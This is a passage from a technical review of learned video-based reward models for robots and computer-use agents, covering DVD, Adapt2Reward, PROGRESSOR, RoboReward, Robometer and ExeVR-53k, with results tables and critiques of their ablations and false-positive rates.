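About half of the videos in each batch show robots, although there are far more human clips than robot clips overall. Many matching pairs therefore combine a human video with a robot video, so the classifier has to learn what the two have in common.

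Chen and colleagues used DVD for planning instead of policy training. In simulation, the program sampled 100 random action sequences, predicted the video each would produce, and carried out one of the five with the highest scores. This is a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, because a false positive can only do harm if it appears among the 100 random sequences.

The robot data consisted of 120 demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks. Adding human clips raised the success rate by about 20 points in scenes with new colours, camera angles or object positions. On three tasks missing from all the training data, the success rate was 33 per cent with robot clips alone and 42 to 55 per cent with human clips added. The model trained only on robot clips closed the drawer in 67 per cent of trials but turned the faucet in 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that it sent the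 arm to the same area whatever the task.

Human clips alone did not seem to be enough either. With Concept2Robot, an earlier reward based on a classifier of human actions, a real robot closed a toy kitchen door in 4 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 5 with random actions and in 7 to 13 with DVD trained on both human and robot video. Concept2Robot also works differently from DVD, so the robot clips may not explain the whole difference. In simulation, DVD's results were only slightly worse with 20 robot demonstrations per task than with 120.

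DVD's mismatched pairs always show different tasks, so it learns to tell closing a drawer from opening one, but it is not trained to give a low score to a robot that closes the drawer only halfway.

### How Adapt2Reward uses failed attempts

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, added the missing failures and replaced the human demonstration with a sentence. They began with Singularity, a video-language model pretrained on 17 million examples, and fine-tuned it on Something-Something-V2. They then trained it on batches of eight human clips, eight successful robot clips and eight failed ones. The failures enter the training as follows:

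1. The program computes embeddings for all failed clips of a task and sorts them into three clusters.
2. Each cluster gets a failure prompt, which is a short series of learned vectors placed in front of the task sentence. The vectors don't correspond to words.
3. Training teaches the model to match each failed clip with the failure prompt of its cluster, and each successful clip with the plain sentence.
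4. After every pass through the data, the program sorts the failures again, because their embeddings have changed.

For closing a drawer, the clusters were easy to interpret. In one, the arm wandered without touching the drawer. In another, it closed the drawer and then reopened it. In the third, it lined up with the drawer but didn't finish closing it.

Let v be the embedding of a clip, t that of its task sentence, and f₁ to f_K those of the same sentence with each failure prompt. For a successful clip, training raises the fraction

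exp(v·t/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(v·fₖ/τ) )

where tⱼ runs over all the task sentences in the batch. For a failed clip from cluster c, it raises

exp(v·f_c/τ) / ( exp(v·t/τ) + Σₖ exp(v·fₖ/τ) )

The failure prompts work like MineCLIP's negative prompts, except that they represent the same task done badly. A clip of a half-closed drawer may match "closing drawer" better than any other task sentence, but training also requires it to match one of the failure prompts better than the plain sentence. When the model scores a robot, the reward is the similarity between the clip and the plain sentence, so the failure prompts seem to matter only during training.

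A separate loss deals with the difference between people and robots. For each clip i, the program finds the set P of clips in the batch that have the same sentence, whether they show a person or a robot, and computes

Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p in P} log [ exp(vᵢ·v_p/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

The alignment loss pulls the embedding of a robot closing a drawer towards that of a person closing a drawer, and away from that of a robot opening one. If the robot's appearance shifted all its embeddings in one direction, robot clips would be too similar to each other, and the loss would penalize that. The model also learns a marker for sentences that describe robot clips, so the text embeddings can account for some of the difference. The loss uses only successful robot clips, so the model doesn't learn from it what failure looks like.

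### New tasks and changed scenes

Yang and colleagues first tested the reward with a planner in simulated scenes like DVD's. They had 280 successful and 280 failed robot clips for each of three training tasks, and no robot clips of the four test tasks. The table gives average success rates on the test tasks, in per cent. LIV is a reward model that compares single images with a sentence.

| Training clips | DVD | LIV | Adapt2Reward |
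|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 19 | 28 | 30 |
| Robot and 3 human actions | 28 | 36 | 45 |
| Robot and 6 human actions | 32 | 39 | 69 |
| Robot and 9 human actions | 40 | 39 | 67 |

Random actions succeeded in 15 per cent of trials. Of the three models, only Adapt2Reward was trained on failures, yet without human clips it barely outperformed LIV. The failure clips evidently helped little on new tasks unless training also included human footage.

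The largest gain, from 45 to 69 per cent, came from human clips of three actions that were neither training nor test tasks. There were no robot clips of these actions for the alignment loss to match with the human ones. The extra variety must have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping the model from overfitting to the few robot tasks, as Yang and colleagues suggest.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DVD. Chen and colleagues had DVD score 20 frames at a time, while Yang and colleagues had every model score all 60 frames at once. They argue that DVD trains on whole videos, but the original model trained on clips of 20 to 40 frames.

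In scenes with new colours, camera angles and object positions, Adapt2Reward succeeded in an average of 68 per cent of trials, over 28 points more than the next best method. The training data for this test included robot clips of the test tasks. The length of the failure prompts noticeably affected success, especially on new tasks, where the rate was 61 per cent with one vector, 69 with two and 63 with four. Yang and colleagues report the best of these as their main result, so some of the advantage may come from tuning on the test tasks.

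In a second set of experiments, Adapt2Reward used its reward to train policies in a simulator with 68 tasks. The robot data covered 12 of them, with 500 successful and 500 failed clips, probably for each task. The human clips covered all 68. On most tasks, the agents did at least as well as those trained on a hand-written reward. That reward only signalled success or failure, so Adapt2Reward had the advantage of giving credit for near misses.

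These experiments also measured how visual changes affect training. The table gives Adapt2Reward's success rates in per cent and their change from the original scene in percentage points.

| Change to the scene | Task | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera angle | push a box from left to right | 91 | +5 |
| New camera angle | push a box onto a book | 81 | −12 |
| New camera angle | move a book up | 97 | −2 |
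| New camera angle | move a book down | 100 | 0 |
| Extra objects | push a box from left to right | 66 | −20 |
| Extra objects | push a box onto a book | 61 | −32 |
| Extra objects | move a box away from a box | 99 | +2 |
| Extra objects | move a box closer to a box | 91 | +4 |

Adapt2Reward was clearly more robust than Concept2Robot, which lost up to 37 points with a new camera angle and up to 54 with extra objects. But a few extra objects on the table could still reduce Adapt2Reward's success rate by a third, even though its training included alignment with human video as well as random crops and colour changes.

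### What the ablations separate

Yang and colleagues compared the full model, which sorts failures into types, with one version trained without failure clips and another that learned from them with an ordinary binary classification loss. The full model did better than both on new tasks and in changed scenes. On a task missing from its training data, the binary version gave high rewards to failed attempts, which is a good reason to sort failures into types instead of just labelling them as wrong.

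No ablation removes only the alignment loss, so we know that failure clips helped but not how much of the robustness came from aligning human and robot videos. Training the same model without that loss, on the same human, successful and failed clips, would measure that contribution.

The researchers also varied the source of the failures. Some came from random exploration, and others were near misses made by adding noise to successful runs or by recording agents trained on the true reward. A model trained on both kinds did better than one trained on either alone, which supports the idea that the failures in the training data need to resemble those the robot will produce.

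Neither source is likely to contain the failures that matter most later. An agent trained on the true reward gains nothing by exploiting mistakes in Adapt2Reward's score. If the model gives a high score whenever the gripper hides the drawer from the camera, a policy trained on that score may learn to keep the gripper there, but one trained on the true reward will do so only by accident. Recording near misses from an agent trained on the true reward also requires having that reward, which a learned reward is supposed to replace.

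The planning tests hardly probe this weakness, because the planner chooses among 300 random action sequences and the training data already include failures from random exploration. The 68-task experiment is a better test because its agents could search for errors in the score. Their high success rates suggest that such errors weren't a serious obstacle on most of those tasks. Much larger failure datasets appeared in 2026, but a fixed dataset of any size can miss failures that a new policy finds.

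### PROGRESSOR: how far along is this frame?

The agent's own frames are the most direct source of examples. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses them to correct a reward model during training. The model compares an image of the present with images of the start and the goal, and uses no text. The correction needs only a score and a supply of the agent's frames, so one could also use it in a video-text reward model to lower the match score between an agent's clip and a sentence. If that score is a cosine similarity, one would first have to choose a baseline.

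To train the model, the program picks frames i, j and g in order from a video of someone doing a task well. The correct progress for the middle frame is

δ = (j − i) / (g − i)

If the frames are numbers 20, 50 and 120, δ is 0.3. The network predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so it can express uncertainty when, for example, the camera moves or the person repeats an action. The agent's reward is

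r = μ − 0.4 H, where H = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

H is the entropy of the bell curve, and it grows as the prediction becomes less certain. This term is a strong first defence against unfamiliar frames, since making σ ten times larger lowers the reward by 0.92, almost as much as going from the goal back to the start. It only helps if the model is uncertain about frames it hasn't seen, and neural networks often are not.

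### Pushing back the agent's scores

Ayalew and colleagues assume that the agent's frames show less progress than the model predicts. At regular intervals, the program takes three frames from the agent's recent rollouts, computes the model's prediction μ for the middle one, and trains the model towards a new target:

target = N(βμ, 1/(g − i)²), with β = 0.9

L_push-back = KL(target ‖ prediction)

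N(m, s²) is a bell curve with mean m and variance s². The program treats the target as fixed while it updates the model. On its own, this update would lower a prediction of 0.7 to 0.63 after one full step and to 0.24 after ten. But the program also keeps training on expert videos with their correct labels, so frames that look like an expert's should keep most of their score.

Ayalew and colleagues tested push-back on six Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each. The agents received no reward from the simulator. Push-back clearly improved the results on several tasks, especially opening a door and hammering. Even without it, PROGRESSOR did better than all five other methods at opening a drawer and reaching a target. The model had learned from 100 expert runs per task in the same simulator, so these experiments tested it on unfamiliar behaviour but not on unfamiliar-looking video.

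The choice of β has much weaker support. The preprint compared several values on the hammer task with a single random seed, and 0.9 gave the highest reward. In the formula, β = 1 would leave the mean unchanged and β = 0 would push every prediction to zero, yet the preprint describes β = 0 as the version without push-back.

The target's narrow bell curve could also counteract the correction. Suppose the model predicts μ = 0.5 with σ = 0.1 for an unfamiliar frame, which gives a reward of 0.85. If the start and goal are 100 frames apart, the target has a mean of 0.45 but a standard deviation of only 0.01. A model that matched it would give a reward of 1.72. The reward rises even though the mean falls, because the entropy term increases the reward as the standard deviation shrinks. Once the standard deviation is the same for all frames, this term no longer affects their order, but it also no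 longer lowers the reward of unfamiliar frames relative to familiar ones. The experiments don't measure this effect separately.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026), a later variant, avoids this by pulling predictions for the agent's frames towards a mean of zero and a high variance, and by basing the reward only on changes in the mean.

### When the agent starts to succeed

Push-back treats every frame from the agent as evidence of poor performance, which becomes false as the agent improves. In the reaching task, the agent was highly successful after a tenth of the training, but its return then fell. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back had begun to penalise behaviour that closely resembled the expert's, but they didn't test this directly, for instance by plotting the scores of successful frames over time.

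A simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a certain frame has true progress δ, and that training uses it ρ times as often as an agent frame as it does as an expert frame. If the model is equally certain in both cases, the two losses balance at

μ = δ / (1 + 0.1ρ)

With ρ = 1, the score settles at 91 per cent of its correct value. If ρ were the same for all frames, their ranking would not change and the agent would still learn the right behaviour. But an agent that reaches the target early and stays there fills its recent rollouts with frames of the finished state. If ρ rises to 10 for those frames, their score falls from 1 to 0.50. A state with true progress of 0.6 and ρ = 1 scores 0.55, so the agent gets a higher score by stopping short of the target.

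For frames that never occur in expert videos, ρ is unbounded and the score goes to zero, as intended. The correction therefore works best when the agent's failures look different from expert behaviour, and becomes risky when the agent succeeds.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, had described this problem for GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's. As the agent improves, the classifier may start to rely on irrelevant details, because little else separates the two. They proposed treating the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the data are successes that resemble the expert's, then

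(1 − η) L_failures = L_agent − η L_expert

where each L is the average loss from labelling those frames as failures. The program can compute both terms on the right, so it can estimate the loss on failures without knowing which frames they are. This did much better than a strong version of GAIL. Applied to push-back, the same idea would cancel some of the pressure on successful frames. It needs a value for η, however, and the true share of successes changes as the agent learns. Ayalew and colleagues instead suggest varying β during training, which they leave to future work.

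*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) avoids training on the agent's frames altogether. It trains a model to predict the time between two frames of an expert video, as a share of the video's length. Training uses pairs in both orders, so that moving backwards gets a negative value, and the model stays frozen while the agent learns. With 100 expert videos per task, this method beat PROGRESSOR and the other methods on nine of ten Meta-World tasks. The agents also received a success signal.

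Since the model never trains on the agent's successes, it can't learn to lower their reward. But a reversed expert video shows a drawer closing again rather than a gripper missing the handle. Zhang and colleagues had already shown experimentally that reversed videos couldn't replace demonstrations from the agent's own simulator, and Liu and colleagues used such demonstrations in their main experiments.

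### The reward learned from kitchen videos

In a separate set of experiments, Ayalew and colleagues pretrained PROGRESSOR on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person videos of people working in their kitchens. In some training examples, they replaced the current frame with one from another video and set the target progress to −1. This teaches the model not to count an irrelevant image as progress, and it requires no robot or agent.

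PROGRESSOR then used the frozen model to weight demonstrations for a real robot arm. Each of four tasks had 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations. The robot learned by imitation, with the error at each step multiplied by exp(0.1r), where r is the predicted reward, so steps with higher predicted rewards counted for more. On average, it succeeded more often than robots trained without weights or with weights from any of three other reward models. The model also gave failed demonstrations clearly lower scores from about the point where they went wrong.

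This is encouraging evidence that a reward learned only from human video can recognise some robot failures. However, the goal image made the task easier. It was the last frame of a successful demonstration filmed by the robot's own camera, so the start, current and goal images all showed the same robot in the same room. The model could compare them without relating the robot to a human hand. A text instruction would not provide a goal image for this comparison. The tests also covered only a few kinds of failure. In the drawer tasks, for example, the arm always missed by a few centimetres.

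The robot learned from a fixed set of demonstrations, so it could not search for false positive rewards. Ayalew and colleagues used push-back only in simulation, with the model trained on simulator videos. They never applied it to the model trained on kitchen videos, so push-back remains untested on a reward learned from human footage.

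## RoboReward, Robometer and ExeVR-53k: training on what agents do wrong

Adapt2Reward learned from failed robot clips, while PROGRESSOR treated the agent's own frames as failures, an assumption that becomes wrong once the agent succeeds. In 2026 several groups assembled much larger collections of failures, some recorded from robots and software agents and others made artificially from successes.

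Footage of competent people can't supply these examples. Suppose every training clip for "close the drawer" ends with the drawer closed. One model might learn to detect a closed drawer, and another to detect a hand pushing a drawer. Both fit the clips equally well, because the push always works. Distinguishing the two models takes a clip in which the push fails, since clips of something else, such as someone pouring tea, show neither a push nor a closed drawer.

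Measuring the problem also requires failed attempts. A reward model's false positive rate is the share of failed attempts to which it gives a high score, so the rate cannot be measured on a dataset without failed attempts, however large.

### Three robot reward models against human judges

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, where evaluators at several sites run robot policies without knowing which is which. They score each run from 0 to 100 and explain their preference between two runs.

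Of the three models, ReWiND was trained on successful robot videos and altered copies of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically generated progress labels. Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over a run, then checked how often the model ranked two runs in the same order as human evaluators did. Guessing would match the evaluators on 50 per cent of pairs. The models matched them on 72 to 77 per cent for picking and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52 and 62 per cent for using tools.

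The three models over-rewarded behaviour such as unsafe contact, careless execution and shortcuts that only look like completion. In one video, a robot lifts a lid with two hands and puts it on the table but knocks it into a bowl, which the instruction forbade. All three models gave this video high rewards. In another, a robot spills nuts outside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

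The examples show over-rewarding directly, but there are few of them. The percentages cover many more runs, but pairs can also end up in the wrong order because a model scores good runs too low. Adding up rewards over steps can also distort the comparison. A robot that gets 80 per cent of the way and then hovers for 100 steps collects 80 points from hovering alone, while one that progresses steadily and finishes in 50 steps collects about 25 if the recording stops there.

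Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding robot videos of those failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as pushing and placing, where mistakes are easy to see. Accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10 per cent, but only when the prompt also gave a reward for every frame of a failed run. RoboArena has no per-frame rewards, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of runs ten times. They kept a scoring that agreed with the evaluator and put its rewards for the worse run in the prompt.

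These gains come from showing the model failed attempts at the task it is about to judge. Tian and colleagues don't report a comparison with adding successful runs to the prompt, so part of the improvement may come from having any example of the task.

An alternative is to leave failures out of training and trust the reward less when the model is uncertain, as PROGRESSOR's entropy term does. Tian and colleagues object that a false positive is a failure scored as a success, so the false positive rate is very hard to calibrate with successes alone.

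### How RoboReward turns successes into failures

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on failures instead of putting the failures in a prompt. The models take an instruction and a video of a complete robot run, and return a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers chose a graded score because, in simulation, agents did much worse when trained with a learned reward that marked only success or failure. A continuous score had no clear advantage over five levels.

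The data come from two sources. Open X-Embodiment supplied up to 1,200 demonstrations from each of its component datasets, all successes with a score of 5. RoboArena supplied runs that include real failures, with the evaluators' scores converted to the five levels. The program then creates more failure examples from the Open X-Embodiment successes in two ways.

*Relabelling* keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model describes the video, and a language model proposes instructions that the robot in the video carried out only partly or not at all. For example, if a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove and the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the run counts as partial progress because the robot did move the pepper. If the new instruction is to clean the pot, the run scores 1, for no progress.

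*Clipping* keeps the instruction and ends the video early, so the robot appears to stop before it has finished. After both steps, a vision-language model checks the examples and discards those whose score doesn't fit.

The dataset has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 are for training and 2,831 for testing. People checked every test example, and no task description appears in both sets. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL on the training set and measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If the correct scores were spread evenly over the five levels, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

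| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B without fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Lee and colleagues also trained the smaller model without some of the artificial failures.

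| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or relabelled instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly improved the overall benchmark result but made almost no difference on RoboArena, the part with real failures. The overall result weights each component dataset equally, so the 1,000 RoboArena runs count for only about a twentieth of it. Nearly all the rest comes from Open X-Embodiment, where the test failures are also artificial. The improvement therefore mainly shows that training on relabelled and clipped videos helps a model recognise other videos of the same kind.

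Without the artificial failures, every Open X-Embodiment video in the training set has a score of 5, and all the low scores come from RoboArena, which uses one type of robot. A model can then learn to give a 5 to any video that looks like Open X-Embodiment. The artificial failures remove this shortcut, even if they don't resemble an agent's mistakes.

Every version in the table also trained on RoboArena's real failures, so the artificial ones may have had little left to add there. The ablation doesn't include a model trained on artificial failures alone and tested on RoboArena, which would show whether artificial failures can replace real ones.

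### Robometer: comparing runs when nobody knows their progress

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on RBM-1M, a much larger collection of successes and failures. It has more than a million entries from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Each entry is a video with an instruction, so a long recording with several described steps or camera views counts more than once.

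| Type of data | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations, mostly successful | 846,139 | 79.9% |
| Robot runs of mixed quality | 140,299 | 13.2% |
| Human and robot videos of the same tasks | 35,902 | 3.4% |
| Human videos only | 37,030 | 3.5% |

Nearly three quarters of the mixed-quality entries come from simulators, so real robot failures are a small part of the million.

For a successful run of T frames, Robometer's training program labels frame t with a progress of t/T. A failed run has no such label, because a robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. It is much easier to tell that the run was worse than a success. The program therefore also gives the network one instruction and two videos, eight frames each, and trains it to predict which video fulfils the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

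- two runs at the same task with different outcomes, such as a success and a failure
- videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them
- a successful video and a rewound copy, in which part or all of it runs backwards.

The loss is the sum of three terms, one each for progress, the comparison, and recognising when the task is complete. In a rewound video, the progress labels fall as the action runs backwards. If a video doesn't match the instruction, its progress labels are zero throughout.

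From pairs of videos showing different tasks, the network could learn to recognise datasets instead of actions. If the matching and non-matching videos always showed different laboratories, the network could tell them apart by their backgrounds. For half of these pairs, the program therefore takes both videos from the same dataset.

Most failed runs are used only for the comparison prediction, which has its own output layers. The agent's reward comes from the progress prediction, so these runs can lower the reward for similar behaviour only by changing the parts of the network that both predictions share.

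### What the comparisons and failures added

Liang and colleagues recorded new test runs at three institutions, some of them with robots that don't appear in RBM-1M. To measure whether a model ranks failed, suboptimal and successful runs correctly, they used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best earlier model, RoboReward 4B, scored 0.50. If there were no ties, Robometer would have put 82 per cent of pairs in the right order and RoboReward 4B 75 per cent.

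The paper's headline figures are gains of 14 per cent in rank correlation and 32 per cent in telling successful from suboptimal runs. It doesn't show the calculation, but both figures seem to come from this one comparison, in which case they would not be separate findings. The difference between 0.64 and 0.50 is 0.14. The text also gives Robometer's score as 0.66 in one place, which is 32 per cent more than 0.50.

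Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so about a third of its advantage came from the method and the rest from the larger dataset.

The next table compares versions of Robometer on the new runs. The first column of results is the correlation between progress score and elapsed time in successful runs, the second is Kendall's τ, and the third is the average gap in final reward between successes and failures.

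| Training | Score and time | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons but no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full version | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full version without rewound videos | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The first three versions look the same when judged only on successful runs, although the first is poor at recognising failure. ReWiND's experiments showed this pattern too.

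Leaving out rewound videos reduced τ by 0.16, more than the 0.10 reduction from leaving out failed runs. Because the test failures were real, this is better evidence than RoboReward's ablation that training on artificial failures helps. Rewinding probably helps partly because a robot undoing its own progress, for instance by putting a cup back where it was, looks much like a rewound success. The program can also rewind any video in the collection, while only a small part of the collection contains failed runs.

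Training on failures seems to help most when they resemble the failures in the test. In the LIBERO simulator, the researchers made failures for both training and test tasks by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to the robot's actions. Adding failed runs to the training data raised τ from 0.74 to 0.92. On real robots, where the test failures had less in common with the training failures, τ rose only from 0.54 to 0.64.

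RL-VLM-F, the method that learns from comparisons between images, also looks weaker on the new test runs. Liang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare the last frames of two runs of different quality, as that method does. It picked the better run 56 per cent of the time, while Robometer, which compared the videos, did so 83 per cent of the time.

None of this shows what the human videos contributed. Liang and colleagues tested versions without failed runs, rewound videos and several other components, but they report no version without human clips. They say only that in early experiments, training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped predict rewards for robots, while EgoDex, another first-person video dataset, did not help. They suspect that the varied and cluttered backgrounds in EPIC-KITCHENS made the difference, but give no figures. Robometer uses EPIC-KITCHENS only for comparisons, not for progress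 labels, because the clips' descriptions and end points are unreliable.

### Policies trained against RoboReward and Robometer

Both groups also trained real robots with their reward models. Lee and colleagues used a robot arm on two tasks that were not in RoboReward's training data. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
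|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Score from a person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

RoboReward clearly worked as a reward here. It produced five fewer successes out of 20 than human scoring on the first task and two fewer on the second, a difference that chance could explain.

Liang and colleagues used another robot and got a less favourable result for RoboReward. The robot's starting policy took a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table in 20 per cent of trials. Training with Robometer raised this to 85 per cent, and training with the smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 70 per cent, while RoboReward left it at 20 per cent.

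RoboReward failed by giving false positive rewards. It often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though training on relabelled instructions should have taught it to notice this mistake. The program then ended the episode as a success, and the policy learned to repeat the mistake.

RoboReward was at a disadvantage in this test because it was trained to score complete runs, but Liang and colleagues also used it to detect success during runs. Repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If a model wrongly reports success in 2 per cent of checks, independently each time, and the program checks 30 times per episode, the model will report success at least once in 45 per cent of failed episodes (1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45). Robometer made the same number of checks, but it was trained specifically to recognise when a task is complete.

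These experiments do test frozen reward models on the rollouts of policies trained against them, but the policies had little freedom to find the reward models' errors. Both groups used DSRL, which leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. The robot can therefore only choose among actions that a policy trained on demonstrations might already take. Training was also short. Lee and colleagues' robot trained for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, so it may have completed fewer than 100 episodes, and Liang and colleagues' robot perhaps half as many.

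Agents in a simulated experiment by Liang and colleagues learned from scratch, which allowed more search. On two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data, the agents learned two to four times as fast with Robometer's reward as with a reward for success alone. The reward model had been trained on successes and failures from the same simulator, so the agents' frames resembled its training data.

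Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models generally produced better agents in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. The CLIP4MC team, by contrast, found that the model with better scores on retrieval tests was the worse reward model. Lee and colleagues tested how well models judged the progress of individual runs in the agents' own simulator, which is much closer to what a reward model has to do. However, most of the models they compared were checkpoints from the training of one network, so the correlation may not hold between models of different designs.

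### ExeVR-53k: desktop recordings and software agents

Researchers have applied the same methods to agents that operate a computer. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExeVR-53k, a dataset of about 53,000 videos, each with a task and a label for success or failure. The model trained on this dataset is called ExeVRM.

| Source | Videos | Who was acting | Failures |
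|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | 23,000 | people | half, artificial |
| ScaleCUA | 7,000 | unclear | half, artificial |
| OSWorld | 23,000 | 30 different agents | 68 per cent, real |

Song and colleagues list ScaleCUA's videos as agent runs in one place and as human demonstrations in another. Depending on how those videos were made, people recorded between 43 and 57 per cent of the dataset, and agents recorded the rest.

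All the videos consist of one screenshot taken after each action, which leaves out a person's pauses and mouse movements as well as an agent's delays. This removes some of the domain shift that filters for desktop tutorials have to deal with. The behaviour still differs, because people who demonstrate a task usually go straight to the result, while an agent may click several wrong cells in a spreadsheet before it finds the right one.

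To make failures from the demonstrations, the program shows GPT-5.2 a stretch of successful video and has it write another instruction that would be plausible on that screen but that the video doesn't fulfil. GPT-5.2 also gives the step at which the mismatch becomes visible. This is the same as RoboReward's relabelling, except that partial success doesn't count.

The test set has 789 examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-VL 8B before and after fine-tuning on ExeVR-53k, and for Seed-2.0 Pro, the best of the other models overall.

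| Test videos | Failures | Before fine-tuning | ExeVRM 8B | Seed-2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on Ubuntu | real | 71.4 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| People on Ubuntu | artificial | 69.0 | 84.0 | 77.2 |
| macOS and Windows | artificial | 66.5 | 89.0 | 81.0 |
| Android | artificial | 64.5 | 83.5 | 78.0 |
| All | both | 67.7 | 84.7 | 80.3 |

ExeVRM outperforms Seed-2.0 Pro on the three groups with artificial failures but not on agents' real failures. Fine-tuning also helped least on the agents' runs, even though the training data included thousands of real agent failures. It raised the smaller 4B model's accuracy on those runs by only 1.6 points, compared with 15.5 on macOS and Windows. A mismatched instruction is evidently easier to detect than an agent's own mistake. However, the agents' runs cover only ten tasks, so the choice of tasks may explain part of their difficulty.

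Song and colleagues report no results on unseen agents or operating systems. The test tasks were new, but the test runs came from the same pool of agent recordings as the training data, which also covers every operating system in the test. Song and colleagues used 30 agents so that the model would not learn one agent's habits. Training without a few of those agents and then testing on them would show whether this worked.

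ExeVRM also missed a larger share of successes by agents than by people. It recognised 78 per cent of the agents' successful runs, compared with 84 to 95 per cent in the other groups. Song and colleagues observe that the model can classify trial and error as failure even when the agent completes the task. Used as a reward, the model would discourage an agent from correcting its mistakes.

No policy was trained with the model as its reward, and its accuracy on a test where half the runs succeed can overstate its value for training an agent that mostly fails. The reported figures imply that it labels about 13 per cent of the agents' failed runs as successes, which is tolerable in the test. But if a beginning agent succeeded in five runs out of 100, the model would reward about four of those five and about 12 of the 95 failures, so about three quarters of its rewards would go to failed runs.

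### What carries over to a cosine score

RoboReward, Robometer and ExeVRM process the frames and instruction together and produce a score or a label, whereas MineCLIP compares separate embeddings of the two. The three models' training examples could still help a contrastive model like MineCLIP.

Relabelled instructions fit contrastive training best. Each would simply be another wrong sentence for its clip, and a more useful one than a random sentence from the batch. Clipped and rewound videos need something more, because their sentence is right and only the outcome is wrong. One could add a loss such as

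L = max(0, m − v_full·t + v_cut·t)

where t is the embedding of the sentence, v_full that of the complete clip and v_cut that of the shortened one. The loss is zero once the complete clip scores higher by a margin m. Adapt2Reward's failure prompts are another way to use such clips.

Better examples may not be enough, however, as Huang and colleagues found with reversed clips and negated instructions. Liang and colleagues tried a version of Robometer that scored each video separately before comparing the scores, as a cosine model must. Its τ was 0.33, about the same as with progress labels alone. Much of the benefit of comparisons seems to depend on the network examining both videos at once.

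Relabelling and clipping also leave the frames unchanged, and rewinding only changes their order. Applied to Minecraft videos, these methods could teach a model that milking a cow is not shearing a sheep, or that walking up to a sheep is only the start of shearing it. They would not produce 16 frames of empty sky, because YouTube players didn't record any.
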